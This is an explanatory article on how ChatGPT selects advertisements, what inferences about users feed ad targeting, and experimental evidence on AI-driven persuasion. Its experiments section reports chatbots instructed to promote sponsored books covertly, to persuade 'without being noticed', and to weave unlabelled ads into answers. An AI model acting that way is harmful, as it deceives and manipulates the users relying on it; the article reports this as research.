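Whether earlier conversations affect the advertisements in ChatGPT depends on the country and the user's settings, so conflicting reports can both be correct. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* says that they do not, "at least not yet". OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, which announced the American test, lists past chats among the things the company matches with advertisements.

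| Region and mode | Current chat | Past chats and memory | Past responses to ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where personalisation is available, all settings on | Used | Used | Used |
| Same, with "Past chats and memory" off | Used | Not used | Used |
| Same, with personalisation off | Used | Not used | Not used |
| Europe, personalised ads with consent | Used | Used where available and switched on | Used |
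| Europe, generic ads | Used | Not used | Not used |
| Free plan without ads | No ads | No ads | No ads |

OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), updated on 24 August, describes two modes of advertising for European users. If users consent to personalised advertisements, OpenAI can use their past chats, their earlier responses to advertisements and information from advertisers. Users who do not consent get generic advertisements, chosen from limited information such as the current chat, location, time of day and device type. OpenAI shows these without asking for consent, relying instead on "legitimate interests", another legal basis under the GDPR. Whether that basis applies here is open to challenge.

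The policy describes a personalised mode that most of the people it covers could not yet use. In October, OpenAI's help page still listed personalised advertisements as "not initially available" in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) or Switzerland. Help Net Security's description therefore fits users there. The help page does not list the United Kingdom in this exception, although the same privacy policy covers British users.

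Outside Europe, sources differ on whether ChatGPT personalises advertisements by default. AdExchanger writes of users who have "opted into" personalised advertisements, while Digiday reports that signals from wider use of ChatGPT are used for personalisation unless the user switches it off. This matters for consent because many people never open the settings.

European users can refuse personalised advertising and keep the same features. Those who refuse all advertising on the free plan get fewer messages and may lose image generation and "deep research", a tool that compiles long reports. The only other ways to avoid advertisements are to pay for Plus or a more expensive plan, or to use Temporary Chat.

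Generic advertising also requires inference, because the orchestrator still has to work out what the user wants. The current chat can be long, and someone who keeps returning to it to discuss moving house may have mentioned children, a salary and a separation in it.

The current chat can also contain older information if ChatGPT uses memory in its answers. For example, it might begin a recipe with "since you are vegetarian". OpenAI lists these personalised answers as a source for advertising only when personalisation is on. When personalisation is off, the system would have to ignore those parts of the chat when choosing ads, and OpenAI does not explain how it does so.

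### What the advertiser learns

OpenAI tells users that advertisers never receive their chats, memories, names or email addresses. Advertisers get totals, such as views and clicks. Digiday's *OpenAI's measurement gaps are keeping ChatGPT ads budgets at test level* confirms that the reports advertisers receive contain no demographic data or prompts, and agencies complain about how little they can measure. Vijaye Raji, OpenAI's chief technology officer of applications, has said that advertisers should not expect reports on the inferred intent behind an advertisement.

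A click can still tell an advertiser something about a person, because the tracking labels that advertisers add to their links stay attached when someone clicks, according to Search Engine Journal. Suppose a lender runs one campaign for people buying a first home and another for people behind on their bills, with a different label in each link. If the matching works well, a visitor who arrives through the second link has probably been discussing money trouble. The lender can infer this without receiving any chat text, and it may learn the visitor's name if they apply for a loan. The lender cannot be sure of the inference, because OpenAI does not guarantee that an ad will follow its context hints.

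Users can also give information to advertisers directly. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced Sponsored Agents. AdExchanger's *OpenAI Says Sponsored Chats Are The Future* describes them as chatbots that users can talk to after clicking an advertisement. The agent bases its answers on information the advertiser supplies. According to the help page, an advertiser sees any messages a user chooses to send it, and nothing else from ChatGPT. An advertiser that keeps those messages could draw inferences from them under its own privacy policy.

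### Matching customer lists

Advertisers can also upload their own lists of email addresses, phone numbers or advertising identifiers from Android phones, according to Search Engine Journal's *LiveRamp Expands OpenAI Deal With First-Party Data Targeting*. They can show a campaign only to people on a list, exclude those people, or bid more to reach them. LiveRamp, a company that links customer records across advertising platforms, offers another way to do this in 11 markets.

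The technology news site 404 Media tested the system in October by placing two advertisements about OpenAI hiring people to read chats. The Insider's *Реклама в ChatGPT подбирается по личным данным пользователей* summarises the findings. OpenAI compares the uploaded list with its accounts, and advertisers can target the people on it only if it has more than 25,000 matches. Advertisers can use smaller lists only to exclude people. OpenAI told 404 Media that it deletes the files after processing them, usually within a day, and that advertisers cannot see which users matched.

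The minimum stops an advertiser from singling out one person but does little to prevent targeting by a sensitive attribute. A pharmacy chain might have a list of 60,000 customers who buy diabetes supplies. If OpenAI's advertising rules allowed the chain to upload that list, and enough of the addresses matched, it could reach the matched customers in ChatGPT even if none of them had mentioned diabetes there. Being careful in conversation would not protect them, because the information would come from their purchases.

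It is unclear whether turning off personalisation removes a user from such audiences. OpenAI lists advertisers' "targeting selections" separately from the signals that require personalisation when it explains how it selects advertisements. Advertisers may not be using customer lists widely yet, since Digiday reports that many companies' lawyers are reluctant to give OpenAI customer data.

### Checks for sensitive chats

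OpenAI does not allow advertisements near sensitive topics, including personal health, mental health and politics. To follow this rule, the system has to infer that a conversation is sensitive, which is the kind of inference the rule is meant to keep out of advertising.

Datta told AdExchanger that ChatGPT receives "millions of requests per minute", too many for people to check. OpenAI therefore uses machine-learning models to apply its written policies. For mental health, the models are meant to distinguish people discussing their own problems, who should see no advertisements, from people learning about the subject, who may see some.

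This distinction is hard to draw because a question like "How long does it take for antidepressants to work?" could come from a patient, a worried parent or a nursing student. The model has to estimate whether the person asking is ill, perhaps from earlier messages in the same chat. If it misses an illness, an advertisement appears next to somebody's account of their depression, whereas wrongly inferring one only loses OpenAI a sale. OpenAI can therefore err on the side of caution, and Datta says that it sets a high bar.

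Even a good model would miss some cases. OpenAI's help page gives no error rate, but suppose, for illustration, that one request in 100 concerned the user's own health and the model recognised 98% of those. Out of every million requests, 200 about the user's health could still carry an advertisement.

Users who try to protect their privacy may make the check less reliable. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* proposes a tool that rewrites messages to reveal less about the writer. It turns "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" The second version gives ChatGPT less reason to save a memory about drug use. But it also looks like a general question, so a model that blocks advertisements only when people discuss their own problems might allow one beside it.

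A check based on topics may also treat a question about halal butchers as shopping and miss what it suggests about the user's religion. Solove sees the same weakness in legal lists of sensitive data. OpenAI says it uses only "nonsensitive" information from past chats, but that limit has the same problem. Income is another gap, because the help page does not list money problems as a sensitive topic and some financial companies may advertise.

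### Checks for users under 18

OpenAI does not show ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to people under 18. It identifies these accounts by the age on the account and, where available, a model that predicts age. The model uses the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, when and how the person uses it, and the general topics they discuss.

Age estimation is the clearest case in which OpenAI says that it infers a personal trait from how people use ChatGPT. Many critics of inference would accept it, because relying on stated ages would expose children who lie about theirs. Requiring consent would work badly, because a teenager who wanted the adult version could refuse to let the company estimate their age. In Europe, OpenAI's legal basis for estimating age is legal obligations or legitimate interests, so refusing personalised advertisements does not prevent it.

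The experiments on real chats offer little guidance on how well OpenAI's age prediction works, because Zaman and Garimella's model had no account data and had to choose among several age brackets. OpenAI has far more information and needs only to separate minors from adults. The model's tendency to underestimate older donors' ages does suggest which adults OpenAI might misjudge.

Errors in estimating age have different consequences from errors in the mental health check. If the model takes a minor for an adult, the minor may see advertisements. An adult mistaken for a minor sees none but may face other restrictions, because OpenAI also estimates age to provide an "age-appropriate experience".

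### Meta, Google and Anthropic

Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to personalise posts and advertisements on its social networks from 16 December. Someone who talked to the assistant about hiking, for example, might see advertisements for hiking boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership to show advertisements. Meta names more topics than OpenAI gives as examples, but it also has to infer which conversations are about them.

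OpenAI and Meta differ mainly in how widely they use what they infer from conversations. OpenAI says the information it uses to select advertisements stays within ChatGPT. Meta planned to add conversations to the information it already had from years of activity on Facebook and Instagram, so a remark to the assistant could affect what someone saw in another app.

Google said in December 2025 that its Gemini app contained no ads and that it had no plans to add them. It does show ads in the AI features of its search engine. For searches through AI Mode, its conversational search feature, advertisers' reports can contain "the best approximation of the user's intent" instead of the user's words, according to Google documentation quoted by Search Engine Journal. Advertisers can therefore receive Google's inference in writing, whereas OpenAI does not share its equivalent with them.

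Anthropic announced in February 2026 that its chatbot, Claude, would remain ad-free, without sponsored links beside conversations or advertiser influence on its answers. It promoted the decision with Super Bowl commercials, including one in which a therapist interrupts her advice to recommend a dating site. AdExchanger's *In OpenAI's Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third* reports that Claude's daily downloads rose from about 63,000 in January to a peak of about 225,000 in mid-February. OpenAI's Benji Shomair replied that the commercials did not reflect ChatGPT, where ads are separate from answers. He acknowledged that he knew of no advertising in "as intimate an environment".

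Refusing advertisements removes one reason to profile users, but Claude's memory can still retain information from past conversations. People who object to a company holding a sensitive inference at all would want to know what is in that memory. Those who care mainly about how the inference is used would see a larger difference between Claude and ChatGPT.

### Other companies and contractors

OpenAI also exchanges information with other companies outside the system that selects advertisements. In the United States, advertisers can send OpenAI records of purchases, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data*. OpenAI's European privacy policy also mentions purchases, and lists measuring and improving advertisements as a reason for collecting this kind of information.

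If advertisers sent OpenAI purchase records, it could use them as Target used its baby registry, for example to learn which chats are typical of people who buy glucose monitors. OpenAI does not describe doing this in its European policy.

OpenAI shares some identifiers with marketing partners so that it can advertise its own products elsewhere. The Keyword reports that OpenAI's American privacy policy of 30 April 2026 allows it to share cookie and device identifiers, which websites use to recognise a browser or phone. OpenAI turns marketing cookies on by default for free users. The identifiers contain no chat text, but a partner can connect them with what it already knows about the same browser.

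Strangers may also read a user's chats, even if advertisers never receive them. According to The Insider, 404 Media found in September 2026 that OpenAI was using contractors to have hundreds of people read real ChatGPT conversations in a programme code-named Project Lily.

The April policy replaced one in which OpenAI had said that it did not process personal data for targeted advertising. *OpenAI Enables Marketing Cookies by Default for Free ChatGPT Users* quotes another statement from the old policy, that OpenAI did not process sensitive personal data "for the purposes of inferring characteristics about a consumer". This restricted what OpenAI could infer from sensitive data, but a company could keep such a promise and still infer a sensitive attribute from ordinary questions about recipes, prams or rent.

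## Whether inferred traits make targeting more effective

An inferred trait is useful to an advertiser only if they can use it to find people who are more likely to buy than those the alternatives would find, or to write a more convincing message. The first benefit can largely be worked out with arithmetic. Researchers have tested the second in many experiments, with conflicting results.

### How inference widens targeting

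The simplest gain from inferring traits is that advertisers can reach more of their intended audience. Suppose a company sells stairlifts and wants to advertise to people who look after an elderly parent. Few chatbot users will have described themselves as carers, but many more will have asked about power of attorney, pill organisers or insurance for an empty house. A model can infer from such questions that they probably look after a parent.

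Inference can also get around targeting restrictions. If a platform bars advertisers from selecting people with diabetes, they can use a permitted topic such as low-sugar baking as a proxy. An automated system that learns to show an advertisement for glucose tablets wherever people tend to click on it may also start targeting low-sugar bakers, even if nobody intended it to.

A trait can also shape the wording of a message. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) divides personalised persuasion into two steps: working out someone's psychological profile and writing a message to suit it. Software could already do the first step, but the second needed human writers, so a campaign could produce only a few versions. A language model can write a separate version for every recipient. Matz and colleagues imagine a company instructing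 a model to advertise toothpaste to an extraverted 33-year-old man who would pay up to $6.

### Why a mostly mislabelled audience can still be valuable

Selecting an audience does not require accurate labels. In an invented example, 2% of a chatbot's 100,000 users have some illness. A model correctly labels 70% of them as having it and wrongly labels 5% of everyone else the same way.

| Invented figures | Labelled as ill | Not labelled | Total |
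|---|---|---|---|
| Have the illness | 1,400 | 600 | 2,000 |
| Do not have it | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
| Total | 6,300 | 93,700 | 100,000 |

Only 1,400 of the 6,300 labelled users (22%) have the illness, but that is 11 times the rate among all users, a lift of 11.

Suppose that one in 50 people with the illness buys a treatment after seeing an advertisement for it, that nobody else does, and that each sale brings in $100. If showing the advertisement to 1,000 people costs $60, an advertiser who shows it to 1,000 random users brings in $40 and loses $20. Showing it to 1,000 labelled users brings in about $444. Even with a much worse model, which correctly labelled 40% of the people with the illness and wrongly labelled 10% of the rest, the advertiser would bring in about $150 per 1,000 labelled users.

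Modest accuracy therefore does little to protect people. The model missed 600 people with the trait, but it correctly identified 1,400 and falsely labelled another 4,900. The advertiser loses very little by showing the mislabelled people an irrelevant advertisement, but those people could lose more if a lender or an insurer used the same label.

The example depends on the trait being rare. Lift can't exceed one divided by the trait's share of the population, so the maximum is 50 for a trait that 2% of people have and 2 for a trait that half of them have. In Zaman and Garimella's study of real ChatGPT histories, the label "female" was right for 76% of the people given it, in a group that was 34% female, so the lift was about 2.2. Nobody has published comparable figures for undisclosed illness in real chats, where the error rates could be better or worse than the ones invented for the example.

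A random audience is also an easy standard to beat. An advertiser could instead wait for someone to ask about the product.

### Whether the request matters more than the person

OpenAI's Samantha Jacobson argued at an advertising conference in New York in October 2026 that what people want matters more to advertisers than who they are. "It doesn't really matter who I am," she said, according to Digiday. She included attributes bought from outside companies among the things advertisers had relied on in the past. She added that earlier attempts at personalisation had "felt really creepy", whereas an advertisement built around someone's question would seem helpful.

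Digiday points out that OpenAI has a commercial reason to say this. The company has promised not to sell user data to advertisers and has talked about preventing narrow targeting, so it needs advertisers to believe that knowing a user's intent is worth more than knowing their identity.

The claim is still plausible for many products. Somebody who asks which running shoes suit flat feet is probably about to buy a pair, while many men who fit the description "sporty man in his thirties" already own some. A request also reflects what the user wants now, and the user can easily see why the advertisement appeared.

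This argument is less convincing when the request itself reveals something sensitive. Someone who asks how to stop bailiffs from taking a car has told the chatbot a lot about their finances, and an advertiser who uses only that request to offer a loan still benefits from the sensitive trait it reveals. A question about a lump or a missed period is just as revealing, although OpenAI keeps advertisements out of conversations about personal health.

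With a stored profile, advertisers can target people outside the conversation, for example by showing a shoe discount beside a work email days later. They can also reach people who are in debt but never ask the chatbot about it.

OpenAI could test Jacobson's claim by choosing advertisements for the same requests with and without information from past chats, then comparing sales. It has not published such a test. Outside researchers have run experiments that address parts of the question.

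### Experiments with chatbots that sell

The strongest evidence that a chatbot can sell products without a detailed profile of the buyer comes from a shopping experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). The researchers asked 2,012 frequent eBook readers to choose a book, which they could keep or exchange for a dollar. A random fifth of the catalogue had secretly been designated as sponsored. Participants used either an ordinary search page or a chatbot running one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

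| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books ranked higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

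Detection accuracy is the share of books a participant identified as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. If people had chosen at random, 20% would have picked a sponsored book. Moving the same products from a search page to a chatbot did not significantly change the share of people who chose a sponsored one, but that share more than doubled when the chatbot was told to persuade. Labels did not significantly reduce the effect.

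The researchers did not vary how much the chatbot knew about the reader, so the experiment cannot show what a profile would have added. It does show that a chatbot can have a large effect when it knows only what someone says during one shopping task. However, this chatbot recommended the sponsored books in its own answers, which OpenAI says ChatGPT does not do.

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Ads that Talk Back*, built a chatbot that inferred a profile of each participant. As the participant typed, a language model assigned the conversation to one of 576 topics and guessed the person's demographics, interests and personality. The system then picked one of ten products for that topic, partly at random. The chatbot worked the product into its answer, using the profile to help personalise how it presented the product. For example, a request for a diet and exercise plan could produce a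 plan that recommended the app MyFitnessPal.

The 179 participants believed they were assessing the chatbot's personality. They were split into six groups of about 30, each using either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o with no advertisements, unlabelled advertisements or a "Sponsored" link. People who used GPT-4o with unlabelled advertisements rated its answers as more credible and helpful than people who used it without advertisements did. They also viewed the products it mentioned about 19% more positively than any other group did. Some thought the links were references. About half of those who had the "Sponsored" link said they never noticed it.

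These results show that people can overlook advertising in a chatbot's answers, but not whether the profiles made the advertising more effective, because every group that saw advertisements saw personalised ones. To isolate the profiles' effect, the researchers would have needed another group that saw advertisements matched to the topic but not to the user. The profiles were also based on no more than 30 minutes of mostly assigned tasks. They were sometimes right, and one user whose education the system had guessed wrote "you're psychic!" Another found the profile creepy even though it was partly wrong.

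In slides about the study, Tang and colleagues give an example of where this could lead: a hidden instruction for the model to subtly advertise a phone to "John, age 32", appealing to his interest in technology and finance, while helping him with something else.

### Messages matched to traits that people reported

In most experiments on tailored messages, researchers ask participants about their traits instead of inferring them. These experiments therefore measure how much an advertiser would gain from knowing a trait almost perfectly.

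Matz and colleagues ran seven such experiments with 1,788 people in total. In the simplest, GPT-3 wrote pairs of iPhone advertisements, such as one for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and one for someone "reserved and quiet". Participants said which they preferred, then completed a personality questionnaire. People who scored higher on extraversion, openness or conscientiousness tended to prefer the version written for people like them, while agreeableness made no difference. In a larger repeat of the experiment, telling participants that an AI had written the advertisements for particular personalities did not noticeably weaken the effect.

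The most realistic experiment compared personalised advertisements with generic ones. The researchers invited back 297 people whose personality scores they already had, and ChatGPT wrote advertisements tailored to each person's most pronounced trait. People who saw a personalised advertisement for a weekend in Rome said they would spend $117 more on the trip than those who saw a generic one, though this estimate is imprecise and only just statistically significant. When the researchers compared each person's answers to both versions, the difference was $58. For Nike trainers, there was no significant difference in either comparison.

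Across the experiments, 20 of 33 tests found a significant benefit from matching. Matching affected people's opinion of an advertisement more than the amount they said they would spend, and nobody spent their own money. Matz and colleagues consider their estimates conservative because they gave the model only one trait and a short instruction. When they supplied several traits at once, ChatGPT wrote disjointed advertisements with a sentence for each trait.

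*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* reports a similar pattern for real political advertisements that had appeared on Facebook in Britain. In two samples, of 440 and 804 people, participants rated an advertisement as more persuasive when its text suited their level of openness. These were again only ratings, so it is unclear whether anyone changed their mind.

Debate experiments come closer to measuring that. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) assigned 820 people to debate either another person or GPT-4. In some debates, one side received basic demographic facts about the other. When GPT-4 had this information about its opponents, they had 81.7% higher odds of moving towards its view than people who debated a human had of moving towards their opponent's. If half of the people who debated a human had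 moved, about 64% of those who debated GPT-4 with this information would have.

Other writers often misread this result. For example, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes 81.2%, the nearly identical figure in the version published in 2025, as the gain over a persuader without personal data. The comparison was with human debaters, so the figure combines the advantage of using GPT-4 with the advantage of knowing the opponent.

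A much larger set of experiments separates the two. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers used personal information in three ways. They gave the model the participant's initial opinion and written reasons, trained models on earlier conversations that included this information and nine demographic and political facts, and had a second model use all of this information to choose the most persuasive of several possible replies.

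Overall, personalisation moved opinions by an additional 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point. By comparison, a conversation in which the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence added another 2.3 points.

This experiment is the best evidence against the idea that tailoring makes models much more persuasive, because it is large and directly compares personalised with unpersonalised conversations. Its relevance to targeting is limited for two reasons. First, a model without a profile can still respond to what a person says over seven turns, so the experiment measures only what a profile adds to a conversation. A profile might add more to a banner or an email, which can't adapt to a person's replies. Second, the experiment assigned everyone an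 issue at random, so it doesn't measure the benefit of choosing whom to approach.

*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests that the results may conflict because experiments use personal information differently. It also describes a series of political experiments in which personalisation looked like the most effective strategy until the researchers added a group that received no personalised answers. Results can also depend on which outcome is measured. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites experiments on charitable giving in which a chatbot's emotional language and personality changed people's trust and empathy but did not consistently change their donations. The choice of outcome may similarly explain why Matz and colleagues found larger effects on ratings than on spending.

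### The cost of tailoring to the wrong trait

Personalising a donation appeal can make it less effective if the personal information is wrong. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in one of two studies, but appeals personalised for a different kind of recipient did worse than generic ones in both.

This matters for inferred traits because so many of them are wrong. Suppose an advertiser sells phones to the labelled audience in the earlier example and rewrites the advertisement for people with the illness. If the new wording raises sales by 20% among the 22% who have it and lowers them by 10% among the 78% who do not, total sales fall by about 3%. The labels are therefore a poor guide to wording an advertisement for something everyone buys, even though they made a profitable audience for a treatment. An advertiser could still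 use them to decide who sees an advertisement and keep its text generic.

Noisy estimates of personality would have a similar effect. Matz and colleagues' scores were up to nine months old but still had an average correlation of 0.88 with new ones. Correlations for the chatbot estimates described earlier ranged from only about 0.11 to 0.44. If the benefit of tailoring shrank in proportion, the $58 gain for the trip to Rome would fall to between about $7 and $29. This is only a rough guide, but even $7 might be worth having, because writing another version costs almost nothing.

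Repetition might also make up for weak effects. *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (2026) tested messages that encouraged people to exercise. People did not rate individual messages higher when the messages were based on their personality scores, but those who saw more personality-matched messages had a different overall impression of the system.

### Traits inferred from the conversation

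Few experiments have tested whether traits inferred from a chat make a model more persuasive. In the most direct one, *Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026), a language model played clients with detailed profiles. Other models tried to change the clients' opinions in a debate, improve their outlook in a counselling session or persuade them to do a favour. A judge, also a language model, scored the result from 1 to 9.

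Han and colleagues found that the persuaders' persuasion scores rose by an average of 18% when they could read the client's true profile. The researchers then hid the profile and had another model infer it during the conversation. For the two persuaders they tested, scores rose by 6.4% when an ordinary model inferred the profile and by 9.1% when a small model trained for the task did. A deliberately unsuitable profile brought little gain. Inferred traits therefore seemed to deliver between a third and a half of the benefit of true ones.

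However, the inferred profiles were only slightly closer to the true profile than the unsuitable ones. They scored between 49 and 54 on the researchers' own similarity scale, where 100 is a perfect match, while the unsuitable profiles scored between 43 and 48. Either the scale is crude or the gain did not come mainly from describing the person accurately. Han and colleagues suggest that identifying the few facts relevant to the dialogue matters more than reconstructing the whole profile.

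The same model, DeepSeek-v3.2, played the clients and judged the conversations, and it may respond to tailoring differently from people. As a check, five people held 50 conversations with a persuader, and simulated versions of them did the same. The two sets of persuasion scores correlated at only 0.45, so the percentages are weak evidence about human users.

The closest test with real people comes from Google DeepMind. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. For one group, the chatbot was given summaries of each person's previous conversations. For another, it was given a summary of each person's answers to a long questionnaire, and for a third, it was given no information about them.

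Participants noticed the personalisation, but it had few effects. The groups felt equally close to the chatbot and were equally likely to accept its impossible suggestions in a final task. The group whose chatbot could draw on earlier conversations accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions, by about a sixth of a standard deviation. That analysis was exploratory and did not correct for the number of comparisons, so the difference could be due to chance. After the first day, people in both personalised groups reported being less inclined to follow the advice than people whose chatbot had no information about them. The memory-based chatbot had no earlier conversations to draw on at that point, so its instructions to personalise may have been responsible.

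This chatbot gave advice and had no product to sell or opinion to promote, and its summaries drew on what people had told it. The experiment is therefore better evidence about memory than about inferred traits. People in every group shared more personal details as the five days went on, and the increase was slightly faster in the group with memory. If that holds outside the experiment, personalisation gives companies more to infer from.

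Newer systems are designed to infer which arguments work on someone. A persuader may find this more useful than knowing the person's age or religion. *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (2026) uses people's past writing to predict what will persuade them. *MERIT* (2026) describes a chatbot memory that covers conversations over several years. For each person, it records which strategies succeeded, why they worked and what the person conceded. Such a record could reveal that someone gives way when they feel guilty, even if it contained nothing on a list of sensitive topics.

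### What the advertisements reveal

Targeting can also expose a trait to outsiders, because the advertisements someone sees partly reflect what a platform has inferred about them. UNSW Media's *Think online ads are harmless?* (2026) describes a study of more than 435,000 Facebook advertisements shown to 891 Australian volunteers. From the advertisements alone, language models inferred traits such as political preference, education and employment status about as well as human judges did, and sometimes better, at less than a hundredth of the cost. Short browsing sessions provided enough advertisements to infer traits. Facebook restricts targeting by sensitive categories, but its delivery system still showed different people different mixes of advertisements. Browser extensions such as coupon finders and ad blockers can read the same pages as the user, so their makers could collect the advertisements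 and build a profile without access to Facebook's data. The study did not cover chatbots, whose advertisements may reveal less if they depend only on the user's current request. Its lead author, Baiyu Chen, advises people to limit what browser extensions can read, but says users cannot fully solve the problem themselves.

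## Which inferences users foresee and accept

People give informed consent to an inference only if they can foresee roughly what kind of trait their messages could reveal and what a company would do with it. They do not need to predict the exact result.

### How well people predict inferences

*Beyond PII* tested which inferences users foresee in mid-2025 with 240 American adults. Each participant read four short texts from SynthPAI, the set of synthetic comments, and rated how likely a language model was to infer each of eight attributes from them. The researchers chose texts that each revealed only one attribute, but did not tell participants.

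Participants recognised the revealed attribute 48% of the time. Random answers would have scored 40%, because two of the five ratings ("likely" and "very likely") counted as recognising it. Participants did best on location and relationship status, at over 60%, and worst on occupation, at 21%. Frequent chatbot users did no better than other participants.

Participants also expected models to infer attributes that the texts did not reveal. A second score, which gave equal weight to recognising the revealed attribute and ruling out the others, averaged 0.58. Someone who answered "unlikely" every time would have scored 0.50.

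The researchers then told participants which attribute each text revealed and asked them to rewrite the text to hide it. Only 28% of their rewrites worked, compared with 50% of ChatGPT's. In one text, the writer recalls that after turning 30 "folks respected me driving them around more", and a model inferred that the writer was a taxi driver. One participant changed this to say that people took the writer more seriously "when I gave them rides", which left the clue in place.

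Participants judged invented comments by strangers, and people may judge their own messages better. But the survey had also made participants alert to privacy risks, and people asking a chatbot for help usually aren't.

### Reactions to inferences from people's own chats

Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, showed 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States what a model could infer from their own chat histories. Participants uploaded their chats to a tool that analysed up to 100 recent conversations, using at most four of the user's messages from each. One model listed facts from the messages, and a stronger one, GPT-5.1, used those facts to infer things the person had not said. For example, it might infer that a software engineer at Google earned $180,000 to $250,000. The tool produced an average of 411 inferences per person and linked each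 to the messages behind it.

Participants explored the results for about 15 minutes, then rated 12 inferences each, two from each of six categories: identity, personality, interests, habits, relationships and goals. In each category, the participant chose one inference that stood out, and the tool added the most sensitive of the rest. One person had only one inference about relationships, so the study covers 215 inferences.

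Most reactions were positive. Participants rated their comfort with the system making an inference at 4.0 out of 5 on average and reported far more interest than distress. One participant compared the tool to a journal because it revealed patterns they had not noticed in their chats. Still, 14 of the 18 participants were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

Participants were much less comfortable with inferences that surprised them. Average comfort was 4.82 for the 82 inferences they found least intrusive and least surprising, 3.17 for the 12 they found intrusive but had expected, and 1.74 for the 23 they found both intrusive and surprising. One woman, shown an inference that she might be socially isolated, said "Oh, my God, it knows." She did not dispute it, but she had not expected the system to infer it from her earlier conversations. The groups are small, but a statistical analysis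 of all the ratings also linked surprise to lower comfort after accounting for intrusiveness. This supports the idea that people are more likely to accept an inference if they foresee it.

Participants were also more often uncomfortable with inferences they did not rate as accurate. They were uncomfortable with 15 of the 166 inferences they rated as accurate (9%) and at least 22 of the other 49 (45%). Some errors occurred because the tool treated the content of a task as a fact about the person. One participant had pasted in a job description, and the tool attributed a detail from it to the participant. Another had brainstormed ideas for a course called "acting for business", and the tool inferred an interest in acting.

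The accurate inferences that made people uncomfortable tended to be about emotional subjects, identity or confidential work. One participant objected to an inference about legal records and gender identity because of "the current political climate". Participants also thought 23 of the accurate inferences were not worth the system having. For instance, one who used ChatGPT mainly for work saw no need for it to remember anything about family.

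Acceptance fell sharply when someone other than the chatbot company would use the inference. The table gives average comfort on the same five-point scale.

| Type of inference | Chatbot company, to improve conversations | Advertisers, to show relevant ads | Other companies' tools, to act for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 215 inferences | 3.75 | 2.58 | 2.34 |
| Interests | 4.17 | 2.89 | 2.61 |
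| Relationships | 3.11 | 2.09 | 2.03 |

Participants were more willing to let the chatbot company use an inference if they thought it useful for the system to know, but usefulness made no difference to their comfort with advertisers using it. Each question paired one recipient with one purpose, so the study can't show whether people objected to advertisers or to advertising, or how they would feel about OpenAI's arrangement, in which the chatbot company itself uses the inference to choose an advertisement.

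Comfort with the chatbot company doesn't necessarily mean informed approval. One participant felt comfortable because they had already "consented and signed away that violation" in return for help with emails, which sounds partly like resignation.

Participants wanted to correct or remove wrong inferences, and to keep some accurate ones while restricting who could use them. They wanted inferences tied to a single task to expire, and thought one mention of a subject was too little evidence for a lasting claim. Several wanted the company to ask before sharing anything with outsiders, and some wanted to approve each action that another company's tool took for them. Participants also used the links to the original messages to work out why an inference was wrong.

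The participants were mostly young and familiar with AI, and people who dread seeing such inferences would probably not have volunteered. The 215 inferences were also not a random sample of the roughly 7,400 the tool produced, since half were the most sensitive available and participants chose the rest. The study is therefore good evidence about why people accept or reject an inference, but weak evidence about how many most users would reject.

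### Showing the model's guess as people chat

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment that showed people a chatbot's guesses about them during the conversation. The researchers read these guesses from the internal activity of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, because a model's own account of its reasoning is unreliable.

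A language model represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers. Chen and colleagues added the phrase "I think the age of this user is" to the conversation and recorded the 5,120 numbers for its last word. They then used a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability, for example that the user is over 64. Other probes did the same for gender, education and economic status. The researchers trained the probes on conversations in which language models played users with known traits.

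They could also push the chatbot's internal numbers towards a particular trait and see how its answers changed. When they asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After they set the user's economic status to low, it said there were no direct flights. A chatbot's guess about a user can therefore affect its answers even if no company has recorded that guess.

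Nineteen people then used the chatbot to choose an outfit, plan a trip and design an exercise routine. They used it once without the dashboard, once with the guesses displayed as percentages, and once with buttons for changing them. After six messages, the guesses about age, gender and education were right 78% of the time. The researchers did not ask participants about their economic status, so they could not check that guess.

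Eight participants were surprised that the chatbot had inferred anything about them at all, or that its inferences were so accurate. Participants used the buttons to correct these inferences and to see how the chatbot would treat someone else. Nearly half noticed biased answers this way. When one man shifted his economic status towards low, the chatbot cut the ten-day Maldives trip he had asked for to eight days. Three people got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. One woman said it made her sad that the settings that produced a better answer "didn't actually match my profile".

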